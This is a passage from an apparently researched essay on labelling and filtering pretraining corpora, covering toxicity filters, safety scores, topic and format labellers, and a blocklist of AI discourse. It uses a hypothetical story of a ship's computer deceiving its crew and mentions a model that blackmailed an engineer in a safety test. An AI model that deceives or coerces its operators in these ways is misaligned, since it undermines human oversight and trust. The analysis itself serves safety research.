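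The same problem occurs with real texts. Scholars' Lab's *Poems with Pattern and VADER, Part 1* applied TextBlob's default method to a collection by the poet Quincy Troupe. TextBlob rated "Come Sing a Song" the most negative poem in the collection, although a reader can easily recognise its approval. The article's author reads it as an invitation to celebrate black life. TextBlob gives the word "black" a negative score, which may be part of the reason for the rating if the poem repeats the word often.

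A modern classifier that takes word order and context into account would avoid many of these mistakes. It could probably distinguish "an awful lie" from "awful weather". But even a perfect measure of sentiment could rate the story of the ship's computer as positive, since the computer speaks warmly to its crew.

None of the other analyses would detect the deception either. All sixteen would give almost the same results for a version of the story in which the antenna really has failed and the computer reports this honestly. Only the few sentences about the true state of the antenna would differ. Both versions would have about the same length, vocabulary and sentiment, could come from the same website on the same day, and would contain no telephone numbers or offensive words.

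### Limits of the search tool and later changes

Search can't fill this gap either. Elazar and colleagues list the lack of fuzzy and semantic search among the toolkit's limitations. Fuzzy search tolerates small differences in spelling, and semantic search finds passages with a similar meaning. Exact-match search does neither, so it misses a lie that the story never calls a lie, just as a word list does. They add that Elasticsearch was not designed for corpora of this size. Building an index can take days, and keeping it online is expensive.

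Later releases of What's In My Big Data have changed little. The documentation for version 0.3.0 still describes a search tool based on Elasticsearch, with indexes for five of the ten corpora and access by request. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI's *About WIMBD* page described the same sixteen analyses of ten corpora. Newer tools such as infini-gram search much larger corpora, but they too look for exact strings.

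The counting half of the toolkit is easier to extend, because it can run any function that takes a document and returns a label. The toxicity classifier processed all of C4 in 3.3 hours for about $31. An equally small classifier trained to recognise descriptions of AIs deceiving people could run in the toolkit at a similar price, though it would need to read whole documents rather than single sentences. Training it would first require collecting labelled examples.

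## Toxicity filters in Dolma and later safety labels

Labelled examples of toxic language have been available since 2017. The Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset contains forum comments that people tagged as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards an identity group. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used it to train content filters for Dolma, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its OLMo language models. About four-fifths of the tokens come from web pages, and the rest from code, Reddit, academic papers, books and Wikipedia.

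### Two classifiers that delete sentences

The Dolma team trained one classifier for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. Both use FastText, a library for simple, fast classifiers. The team needed the speed because it started with about 200 terabytes of raw text. Each classifier represents every word and every pair of adjacent words as a list of numbers, averages these lists over a sentence, and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1.

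The names of the two classifiers are misleading. The positive examples for "hate" were all tagged comments except those tagged only as obscene, so an insult to one person counts as hate even if it mentions no group. The positive examples for "NSFW" were the comments tagged as obscene. Soldaini and colleagues point out that this classifier catches toxic comments on sexual or obscene topics, not sexual content in general.

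The filter splits each page into sentences, scores each one, and deletes only those above a threshold. This removes less text than C4's filter, which drops whole documents, but it can leave odd gaps. If a robot in a story screams an obscene threat at its operator, who then switches it off, the filter would probably delete the threat and keep the shutdown. The training text would then show an operator switching off a robot for no apparent reason.

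The toxicity filter covers Dolma's web pages and Reddit posts, but not its books, papers and encyclopedia articles. The team also excluded 26,123 banned or NSFW Reddit forums. Most of the books date from before 1927, so they contain little about computers.

### A threshold tested on benchmark scores

Most sentences score close to 0 or 1, so the team compared two very different thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the web text, while 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent.

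To choose a threshold, Soldaini and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change only one decision about the data. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens of each version of the data. They then compared the models on eight tests of science knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The stricter threshold generally gave better scores.

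The team adopted the looser threshold anyway. Dolma's filters for quality, duplicates and toxicity overlap very little in what they remove, so the removals add up, and the stricter threshold would have left the corpus short of its target size. Soldaini and colleagues planned to start later versions with more web text and filter it more strictly.

None of the eight tests measures whether a model produces toxic text or deceives people. The ablations show only that the models answered the test questions better after the filter removed about a third of the text. Most of that third is very unlikely to have been toxic in the ordinary sense, since the filter cut sentences with scores as low as 0.0004 out of 1. Much of the benefit may have come from removing text that was poor for other reasons.

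To check for one kind of bias, Soldaini and colleagues ran their classifier on Reddit forums for particular countries. The share of comments it flagged differed by less than 5 percent between any two locations. This is reassuring about national varieties of English, but it doesn't test dialects within a country, such as African American English, which C4's blocklist often removed.

The team notes in a footnote that toxicity has "no single definition". Definitions vary with the task and with the social identities of the people who build a dataset, and annotators' beliefs affect what they label as toxic. In practice, text counts as toxic in Dolma if its resemblance to what the Jigsaw annotators tagged exceeds a cut-off, which the team set partly to keep enough tokens.

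Other developers have made different choices, and many have disclosed less. According to a survey in the Dolma paper, OpenAI used word lists and classifiers to remove documents that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's pretraining data. Google identified toxic text for PaLM 2 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, but didn't publish the threshold. Meta appears to have left toxic text in Llama 2's corpus and dealt with it later in training. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a corpus was filtered for toxicity unless they also know the classifier, the unit of text and the threshold.

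### What the datasheet documents

Dolma's published documentation includes these details and a datasheet, which is a standard set of questions and answers about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, distribution and upkeep. For each source, the datasheet gives the download dates and the filtering rules, often with the share of text each rule flagged. It also covers licences, consent and how people can request the removal of text about them.

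The datasheet is especially helpful on excluded text. Every web document in Dolma keeps its original address, so a researcher can retrieve the page from Common Crawl and compare it with Dolma's copy. Because other filters also deleted text, the researcher would have to rerun the toxicity classifiers to see which deletions were due to them. This is much more work than reading a published list of removals, but it allows the kind of check that Dodge and colleagues recommended.

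The datasheet partly conflicts with the rest of the paper. It gives the share of data flagged by the toxicity filter at the 0.4 threshold as 1.01 percent, while the main text gives 5.5 to 7.3 percent. One datasheet answer also describes removing whole documents that contain toxic sentences, although the method described elsewhere removes only the sentences. The paper does not explain either difference.

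More basically, the datasheet's questions don't cover what the texts depict, so a team could answer them all without finding out whether its corpus contains any stories about AI. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect a corpus this large by hand, and that they cannot fully describe the potential harms of including or excluding particular content.

### Text about harm and harmful text

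Dolma's filters classify sentences as toxic or non-toxic. They can badly misclassify text from a page on suicide prevention, which shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) therefore uses three labels. "Safe" text has nothing to do with the harm in question, "Topical" text discusses it, and "Toxic" text promotes it or helps someone carry it out. Each page gets one label for each of five harms.

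| Harm | Example of Topical text | Example of Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | neutral record of extremist activity | endorsement of terrorism |
| Ideological harm | analysis of a conspiracy theory | health disinformation |
| Sexual content | clinical advice on sexual health | graphic exploitation |
| Illegal activities | article on cybersecurity awareness | guide to financial fraud |
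| Self-inflicted harm | addiction recovery programme | romantic account of suicide methods |

Mendu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to assign these labels to a million pages from each of three corpora. The third, FineWeb, is a more recent filtered version of Common Crawl.

| Corpus | Toxic, any harm (%) | Topical, any harm (%) | Toxic, hate and violence (%) | Topical, hate and violence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
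| Common Crawl | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| C4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| FineWeb | 3.9 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

In C4, pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote it by about nine to one, so a filter that removed every page on the subject would be wrong about 90 percent of the time. The share of Topical pages, which discuss such material without promoting it, is higher in C4 and FineWeb than in raw Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute the difference to quality filters that remove shopping sites and so leave a larger share of news, health and law.

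To validate the prompt, two in-house experts labelled 491 pages by hand. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the Toxic label, the prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. On the same pages, Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of 0.51.

Precision on C4 is probably lower than 0.87, because Topical pages there outnumber Toxic ones by three to one, while the test pages have about five Topical labels for every four Toxic ones. The results also depend on which model runs the prompt. Recall fell to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B. Mendu and colleagues tuned the wording for GPT-4o, so an auditor who uses the prompt with another model needs to validate it again.

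The prompt did worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61. The researchers attribute this to "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful statement or act without endorsing it. These pages were also hard to classify for HarmFormer, a distilled labeller with 149 million parameters trained on the prompt's labels for about 250,000 pages. HarmFormer's overall recall for toxic pages was 0.81, but it found only 44 percent of those promoting hate or violence. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so they don't count any mistakes HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o.

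Writing about AI also includes many pages that report bad conduct without approving of it, such as a newspaper article about a model that blackmailed an engineer in a safety test. A classifier for stance towards AI conduct would have to handle many such pages, and the results for hate and violence suggest that they would be hard to classify correctly.

Mendu and colleagues tested how six existing base models continued snippets from web pages. The models produced toxic text after 76 percent of toxic openings, compared with 12 percent of safe or topical ones. This shows how strongly a prompt affects the next few sentences. The researchers did not train a model on text filtered by their labels, so the results don't show how either kind of text affects a model during training.

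### Scoring, rewriting and tagging unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on text they had sorted by safety, scoring each document from 0 to 5 according to its most harmful content.

| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing unsafe |
| 1 | mild swearing, mention of alcohol |
| 2 | minor personal insults, casual financial advice |
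| 3 | stereotypes, brief mention of a crime or self-harm |
| 4 | slurs, conspiracy theories, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | violent threats, instructions for illegal acts |

This scale distinguishes between documents less well than the three labels from Mendu and colleagues. A brief mention of a crime scores 3, so a sober news report can score worse than a page of personal insults. A single number also can't show whether a document scored 3 for its subject, its language or its opinions.

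GPT-4o-mini's scores on a sample of FineWeb served as the reference. To label the whole corpus more cheaply, Maini and colleagues combined a small trained classifier with the language model Qwen 2.5-7B and took the higher of the two scores. This combination caught 95 percent of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, and 75 percent of those it had scored 3 or above. A profanity checker of the kind used for earlier corpora caught 3 percent and 9 percent of these two groups, respectively. The combination predicted exact scores poorly, with an F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.36 averaged over the six scores. The team accepted many false alarms because it wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

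LLaMA 3.1-8B, one of the models the team tried, wrongly gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses. The article jokingly described the sun as a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you", which the model misinterpreted as suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure.

Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite documents scoring 1 to 3 in educational formats. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. They turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why, and then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles. They also inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations likely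 to lead to the marker.

The researchers tested these steps with models of 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, every model received the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals, and nearly all of them refused harmful requests afterward. Because ordinary fine-tuning is known to erode safety training, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

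| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8 |
| Score 0 plus rewritten documents | 33.6 |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0 |
| All steps, including warning markers | 8.4 |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model slightly less safe than not filtering. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but documents scoring 0 also differ from the rest in subject and style, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of safety. The added text had a clearer benefit, because each addition lowered the rate. Average scores on standard benchmarks stayed between 42.7 and 43.5 percent.

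The refusal dialogues are examples of conduct because they show someone declining to do harm. Many of them don't show an AI, because the team replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations to vary the text. The safety score can't record that these dialogues show a model how to turn someone down, so a dialogue with a firm refusal could score 0, the same as a soup recipe.

### Whose conduct the categories cover

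Maini and colleagues also propose that every new corpus come with a safety report card showing the distribution of scores and the frequency per million tokens of phrases from 14 categories of harm. The categories include violent crime, hate, defamation, weapons, privacy, self-harm and election fraud, and each has a list of about 50 phrases. The phrase counts don't distinguish between discussing a harm and doing it. The list for self-harm includes "suicide hotline", and the list for hate includes "hate speech", so a charity's helpline page and an essay against bigotry both make a corpus look more harmful.

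None of the 14 categories, and none of the five used by Mendu and colleagues, concerns the conduct of an AI. They cover crimes and abuses that people commit, or text that could hurt or mislead a reader. The closest is "Code Interpreter Abuse", whose phrases include "escape sandbox" (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted code), "disable safeguards" and "overstep permissions". Alignment researchers worry about AI systems doing these things, but the category's count would combine stories about an AI breaking out of its sandbox with manuals for human hackers.

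Adding "AI misconduct" as a sixth harm to Mendu and colleagues' scheme wouldn't be enough. They label a text Topical or Toxic by what it does for its readers, such as informing them about fraud or teaching them to commit it. The story of the ship's computer doesn't teach or urge anyone to deceive a crew, so it would most likely count as Topical, as would a research paper on detecting deceptive AI. A story in which the computer considers lying and then tells the truth would probably get the same label.

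The scheme is still a useful model for AI labels. Mendu and colleagues showed that people can agree fairly well on whether a text discusses a harm or promotes it, and that a language model can apply the distinction to millions of pages.

### Toxic text that makes alignment easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a corpus with more toxic text does not always produce a less safe model. An auditor who assumes that it does may therefore misjudge which of two corpora will produce the safer model.

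Their reasoning starts from how language models represent concepts. A model seems to encode many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept then disturbs others. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* by its closest neighbour:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

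Here v(i) is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another or points exactly opposite to it. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced their entanglement. A model that has seen little toxic text might therefore entangle toxicity with other concepts, which would make toxicity harder to remove without side effects.

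Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points and trained each mixture twice. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of models trained with 4chan data.

Next they applied several methods for reducing toxicity: a prompt asking for respectful output; steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes; supervised fine-tuning on example answers; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100, scored by Perspective API, on prompts from Toxigen, a dataset about demographic groups. The number in brackets is the model's prediction loss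 on ordinary web text. A lower loss means the model has kept more of its general ability.

| Method applied after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
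| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Before any of these methods were applied, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic. Afterwards it was less toxic in every row, although the difference was small for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged its general ability more, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model with medium steering scored 28.3 at a loss of 2.72.

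The effect also appeared when the researchers attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Without steering, about 80 percent of attacks succeeded against either model. Strong steering cut this to 46 percent for the C4 model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. Steering worked best when around 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again beyond that.

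Li and colleagues overstate their results when they describe their work as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. They tested one small model design, trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens, and drew the toxic text from a single forum. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total. A comparison with models trained on C4 plus polite forum posts would show how much of the benefit came from toxicity and how much from extra informal writing. C4 itself also contains toxic text, which Mendu and colleagues put at 2.1 percent.

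The results make it hard to treat a toxicity label as a measure of risk. The label correctly predicts which base model will write more toxic text, but most people use models that have been through post-training, which can reverse the ranking. The model that Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest documents provides similar evidence. A toxicity percentage describes the corpus, and how toxic text in the corpus affects a finished model depends on how developers train the model afterward.

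It is an open question whether the same holds for depictions of AI misconduct. Li and colleagues suggest studying other alignment-related features but tested only toxicity. If their explanation carried over, a model that had never read about a deceitful AI might be harder to steer away from deception. Developers could use Tice and colleagues' method before anyone settles this question, because it adds documents about well-behaved AIs and doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the corpus for alignment.

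## Topic and format labels: WebOrganizer and Essential-Web

An auditor can't tell from a toxicity label whether a page is a short story, a news report or a research paper. Web addresses don't help much either, because there are too many websites. In a Common Crawl sample of 200 billion tokens, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

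WebOrganizer gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is the page's subject, and the format covers its style, purpose and venue. For example, a research paper about court rulings has the topic Crime & Law and the format Academic Writing.

### Choosing the categories

Wettig and colleagues began with existing catalogues of the web, including the volunteer-built directory Curlie, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's subject hierarchy. They drafted broad categories and asked Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to sort sample pages into them. Then they read the results, rewrote the definitions and repeated the process.

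WebOrganizer puts mathematics under Science & Technology and recipes under Tutorial so that each category covers a reasonable share of the web. A model also had to be able to apply the categories using only a page's text and URL. WebOrganizer merges comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble choosing between them.

None of the 48 definitions mentions artificial intelligence. The smallest topic, Adult, makes up 1.1 percent of the 200 billion tokens, and any smaller subject was likely to be grouped under a larger topic.

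Topic and format are nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues measured a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 between them, on a scale where 0 means that one label gives no information about the other and 1 means that each determines the other. They also used a standard algorithm to group the pages by similarity. The groups overlapped much more with topics (0.46) than with formats (0.13), so an auditor who wants to separate fiction from news can't rely on automatic grouping.

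### The distilled labeller

Running a model with 405 billion parameters on every page of a web corpus would be extremely expensive. Wettig and colleagues instead trained a distilled labeller, a small classifier that imitates the large model's labels. They trained one for topics and one for formats, in the same way:

1. They wrote a prompt containing the page's address, up to 50,000 characters of its text, the 24 definitions and five worked examples of borderline pages. The definitions appeared in a new random order for each page, because a model may favour options in certain positions.
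2. The large model answered with a letter from A to X. The team recorded the probability it gave to each letter, so a page about a robot film might get 0.6 for Entertainment and 0.3 for Science & Technology.
3. A classifier with 140 million parameters learned from a million pages labelled by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much cheaper model.
4. The classifier then trained on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter model.
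5. The team compared the classifier with the large model on pages that neither training stage had used.
6. The classifier labelled the whole corpus, and the team stored its most probable topic and format for each page.

During training, the classifier learns to match the large model's probabilities as well as its first choice. The usual way to do this is to minimise

L = − Σ p(k) log q(k)

where p(k) is the large model's probability for category *k*, q(k) is the classifier's, and the sum runs over all 24 categories. The classifier can thus learn that the film page is partly about technology, although the stored label will only read Entertainment.

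The classifier chose the same topic as the large model on 93.5 percent of test pages and the same format on 91.8 percent. The lowest accuracy for any single category was 87.1 percent for topic and 80.5 percent for format. The first stage helped most with such low-accuracy categories. Without it, the lowest format accuracy was 74.1 percent.

These figures cover only pages where the large model gave one category a probability of at least 75 percent. The excluded pages, 14 percent for topics and 21 percent for formats, are the hardest to label. They could easily include discussions of AI that mix technology with film, politics or business. The figures also measure agreement with the large model, which is slightly inconsistent. When the team changed the random order of the prompt, the model repeated its topic label on 98 percent of the test pages and its format label on 97 percent.

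Other researchers have reused both the categories and the method. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) first labelled 100 texts by hand and used them to choose the best large model for labelling. That model labelled a million Romanian pages, which they used to train a small classifier. They found that Romanian web text contains more about finance, health and politics than English web text, and less about software. Checking 100 texts is useful for choosing a model, but it averages only about four texts per topic.

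### Twelve categories for 24 trillion tokens

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), from the company Essential AI, is the largest corpus with labels of this kind. It contains 23.6 billion labelled English pages, or 24 trillion tokens, from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024. Each page has a label in each of twelve categories, and can have a second label in a category where two fit.

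| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Subject | a library-style code at three levels of detail |
| Educational objective | mental process required; kind of knowledge |
| Document type | the team's own list of page types; WebOrganizer's formats |
| Content quality | depth of reasoning; technical correctness; education level |
| Text extraction | leftover web code and similar errors; missing content |

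Essential-Web used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to label 104.6 million pages, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on those labels. The small model receives only the page, without instructions, and writes a short string of codes. Its output averages 51 tokens, compared with 791 for the large model, and it runs 50 times faster. Labelling the whole corpus still took about 90,000 GPU-hours.

Hojel and colleagues tested both models against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

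κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Two annotators count as agreeing if they share any label, which is lenient because each can give two. Averaged over the twelve categories, the large model scored 0.74. The small model scored 0.71 on random pages and 0.73 on science pages, so Essential-Web describes it as within 3 percent of its teacher.

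The scores behind this average vary widely by category. On random pages, the small model's kappa was 0.88 for WebOrganizer's formats and for broad subjects, but 0.63 for the most detailed subject codes and 0.27 for extraction errors. The last figure is low partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was already above 70 percent for extraction errors. The small model's observed agreement in that category was 79 percent, while the large model's was 93 percent, with a kappa of 0.74.

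An auditor would face the same difficulty with a label for AI deception, which would be rare. If two annotators each applied it to 1 percent of pages, they would agree on 98.02 percent by chance, so 99 percent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.49.

Hojel and colleagues also asked six people to label pages in four of the categories. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a model. The team takes this as support for using models as the reference. But the two models in this comparison agreed with each other even more (0.81), which could mean that they share biases or that they label more carefully than people do. Shared biases would be a bigger concern for labels about AI conduct, since Trabelsi and colleagues found signs that models favour AI.

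### A subject code for artificial intelligence

Essential-Web's subject codes come from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart to the Dewey system that many libraries use. John Mark Ockerbloom created the Correspondence by starting from Dewey's 1922 edition and adding newer subjects such as computer science, as he explains in *About the Free Decimal Correspondence* on Everybody's Libraries. He released the latest version in August 2010.

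Essential-Web's three levels stop at three digits, which is too coarse to single out AI. The modern Dewey system places AI under 006, which OCLC, the system's owner, describes in *006* as "Special computer methods". AI itself needs a decimal, and the *cadre de classement*, a shelving list from the French university library at Université Savoie Mont Blanc, puts expert systems and artificial intelligence at 006.3. Essential-Web can store decimals, and one of its filters uses 005.1 for programming. But Ockerbloom gave decimals to only some subjects, so an auditor should check the public code list for 006.3 before planning a search around it.

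Such an entry would mostly contain technical writing. The French library's list divides 006.3 into machine learning, neural networks, knowledge-based systems, language processing and computer vision. A paper on detecting deceptive models would probably be there, among many more on recognising images. A novel about a deceptive model would be under 8 (literature), a film about one under 7 (arts and recreation), and a proposed AI law under 3 (social sciences).

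Hojel and colleagues use a simple method to estimate what share of the pages on a subject receive the matching code. They chose 42 mathematics websites by hand and treated every page on them as mathematics. The small model gave the mathematics code to 97.6 percent of these pages, but to only 0.52 percent of the whole sample. An auditor could test a code for AI research in the same way, using websites devoted to the field. A label for AI deception would be much harder to test, because few websites consist almost entirely of stories in which an AI lies.

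### Labels for raising benchmark scores

Wettig and colleagues wanted to document what corpora contain and to find a mixture of pages that would improve a model's test scores. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense that the Dolma team also used, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

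They then trained models with about a billion parameters on the predicted mixtures. Choosing both topics and formats this way raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6 percent. Two existing quality filters did about as well. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages, reached 54.2 percent, and DCLM-fasttext, which keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, reached 55.1 percent.

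All three methods changed the proportion of each kind of text in the training data. The table shows each kind's percentage of the original corpus and of the text each method selected.

| Label | Corpus | Best mixture for both tests | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
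| News Article | 9.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

The original corpus has slightly more academic writing than creative writing, but the mixture chosen for the two tests has more than 40 times as much. The two quality filters differ by less than one point on the tests, but DCLM-fasttext leaves about four times as much creative writing as FineWeb-Edu. A developer who chooses between them only on benchmarks therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much fiction is in the training data. If stories about AI follow the same pattern as other fiction, this choice also affects which AI characters the data includes. Wettig and colleagues did not measure this, and none of their nine tests covers dispositions such as honesty towards an operator.

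Hojel and colleagues likewise used their labels to select text for mathematics, programming, medicine and science, then tested the resulting models on questions in those fields. Their science dataset beat the best earlier open dataset by 24.5 percent in relative terms. The filter that produced it accepts computer science and formats such as Academic Writing and Knowledge Article, but not Creative Writing. The resulting training data could include many papers about AI and almost no fiction about it.

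### Where writing about AI ends up

Applying WebOrganizer's definitions by hand gives a rough idea of where different kinds of AI discourse would go.

| Text | Likely topic | Likely format |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper on deceptive AI | Science & Technology or Software Development | Academic Writing |
| Encyclopedia article on a film about a murderous computer | Entertainment | Knowledge Article |
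| Chapter of a novel about a ship's computer | the subject of the chapter | Creative Writing |
| Critical essay on that novel | Literature | Nonfiction Writing |
| Newspaper report on a proposed AI law | Politics | News Article |
| Newspaper interview with an AI researcher | Science & Technology | Audio Transcript |
| Forum thread about a chatbot's false answers | Software | Comment Section |
| Guide to a video game with an AI villain | Games | Tutorial |

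WebOrganizer labels a story by the topic of its contents and reserves the topic Literature for writing about literature, the humanities and related subjects. In the prompt's example, an excerpt from a book about a first date belongs under Social Life. A chapter of a novel in which a spaceship's computer navigates an asteroid field might count as Science & Technology, and one in which it comforts a lonely crew member as Social Life.

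Chatbot conversations have no obvious format label. They resemble Audio Transcript, which covers spoken language, Comment Section, which covers pages with several posts, and Q&A Forum, which covers sites where users answer one another's questions. A conversation pasted into a blog post could also be labeled Personal Blog. This is a serious gap for alignment research, since these pages show directly how an AI assistant behaves.

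WebOrganizer's topics and formats combine into 576 cells, and a single cell can hold opposite portrayals of AI. The lying and honest versions of the ship's computer story would share a cell, so a developer who doubled the number of pages in it would double both portrayals. Essential-Web's labels are much finer and occur in 14.1 million different combinations, but the two versions would still have the same subject code, page type, reading level and depth of reasoning.

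Conversely, one kind of portrayal is spread over many cells. An AI that accepts shutdown could appear in a short story, a safety paper, a game guide or a forum thread about a robot vacuum cleaner. Any selection of topics and formats that collected all of these would also collect an enormous amount of unrelated text. Wettig and colleagues warn that a small set of categories can "obscure important phenomena", and suggest that future schemes allow several labels per page. This would help with the robot film that is about both entertainment and technology, but it would separate the two ship's computers only if one of the new labels described conduct.

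### Sampling and separating fiction

The labels are still useful for deciding which documents to examine. Suppose, for illustration, that 1.9 percent of a corpus's documents are labeled Creative Writing, that 1 percent of those show an AI deceiving someone, and that 0.01 percent of all other documents do. A random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about three that show such deception. If half the sample came from Creative Writing, it would contain about 50.

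The auditor can then estimate the rate for the whole corpus by weighting each part by its size:

overall rate = Σ W(h) × r(h)

where W(h) is the share of documents in part *h* and r(h) is the rate measured there. In this example, the overall rate is 0.019 × 1% + 0.981 × 0.01%, or about 0.029 percent. About a third of that comes from outside Creative Writing, where the sample of 5,000 would be expected to contain only half a portrayal. Sampling by format would therefore supply plenty of fictional examples, for instance to train a classifier, but the auditor would need many more documents of other kinds for a reliable total. Johnson and colleagues use WebOrganizer's labels in their study of narrative, and Dolma 3, a later version of the Allen Institute's corpus, comes with labels of this kind.

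Format labels also make it easier to test whether fiction about AI affects models differently from other writing about AI. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude's expectations about AI came mainly from science fiction. A researcher could remove documents that mention AI and are labelled Creative Writing from one copy of a corpus, remove the same amount of AI news or research from another copy, and compare models trained on each.

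The separation would be imperfect because stories also appear outside creative writing. An encyclopedia's plot summary can describe the murders a fictional computer commits and still count as a Knowledge Article, and fan fiction posted in a forum may count as a Comment Section. Unless the researcher also searched those formats for plot summaries and stories, the model would still learn about many of the same characters.

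Anyone who reuses these labellers to label conduct should also check how much of each document they read. WebOrganizer's classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens. For documents over 30,000 characters, Essential-Web's labeller is given only three excerpts of about 10,000 characters each, from the beginning, the end and a random point in the middle. That much text is usually enough to recognise a novel, but it could easily leave out the one paragraph that reveals the computer's lie.

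## The blocklist of AI discourse in the Alignment Pretraining study

No label in WebOrganizer or Essential-Web reliably identifies writing about AI systems. Tice and colleagues needed to find such writing to compare a model trained on an ordinary corpus with one trained on the same corpus minus its AI discourse. They wrote their own lists of terms and searched 550 billion tokens for them.

### Nine groups of terms and two rules

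The blocklist has 685 terms in nine groups.

| Group | Terms | Examples | Effect of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | flags only with a negative term |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | flags only with an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | flags only with an intelligent entity |
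| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | flags only with an intelligent entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | flags only with an intelligent entity |
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | flags immediately |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | flags immediately |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | flags immediately |
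| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | flags immediately |

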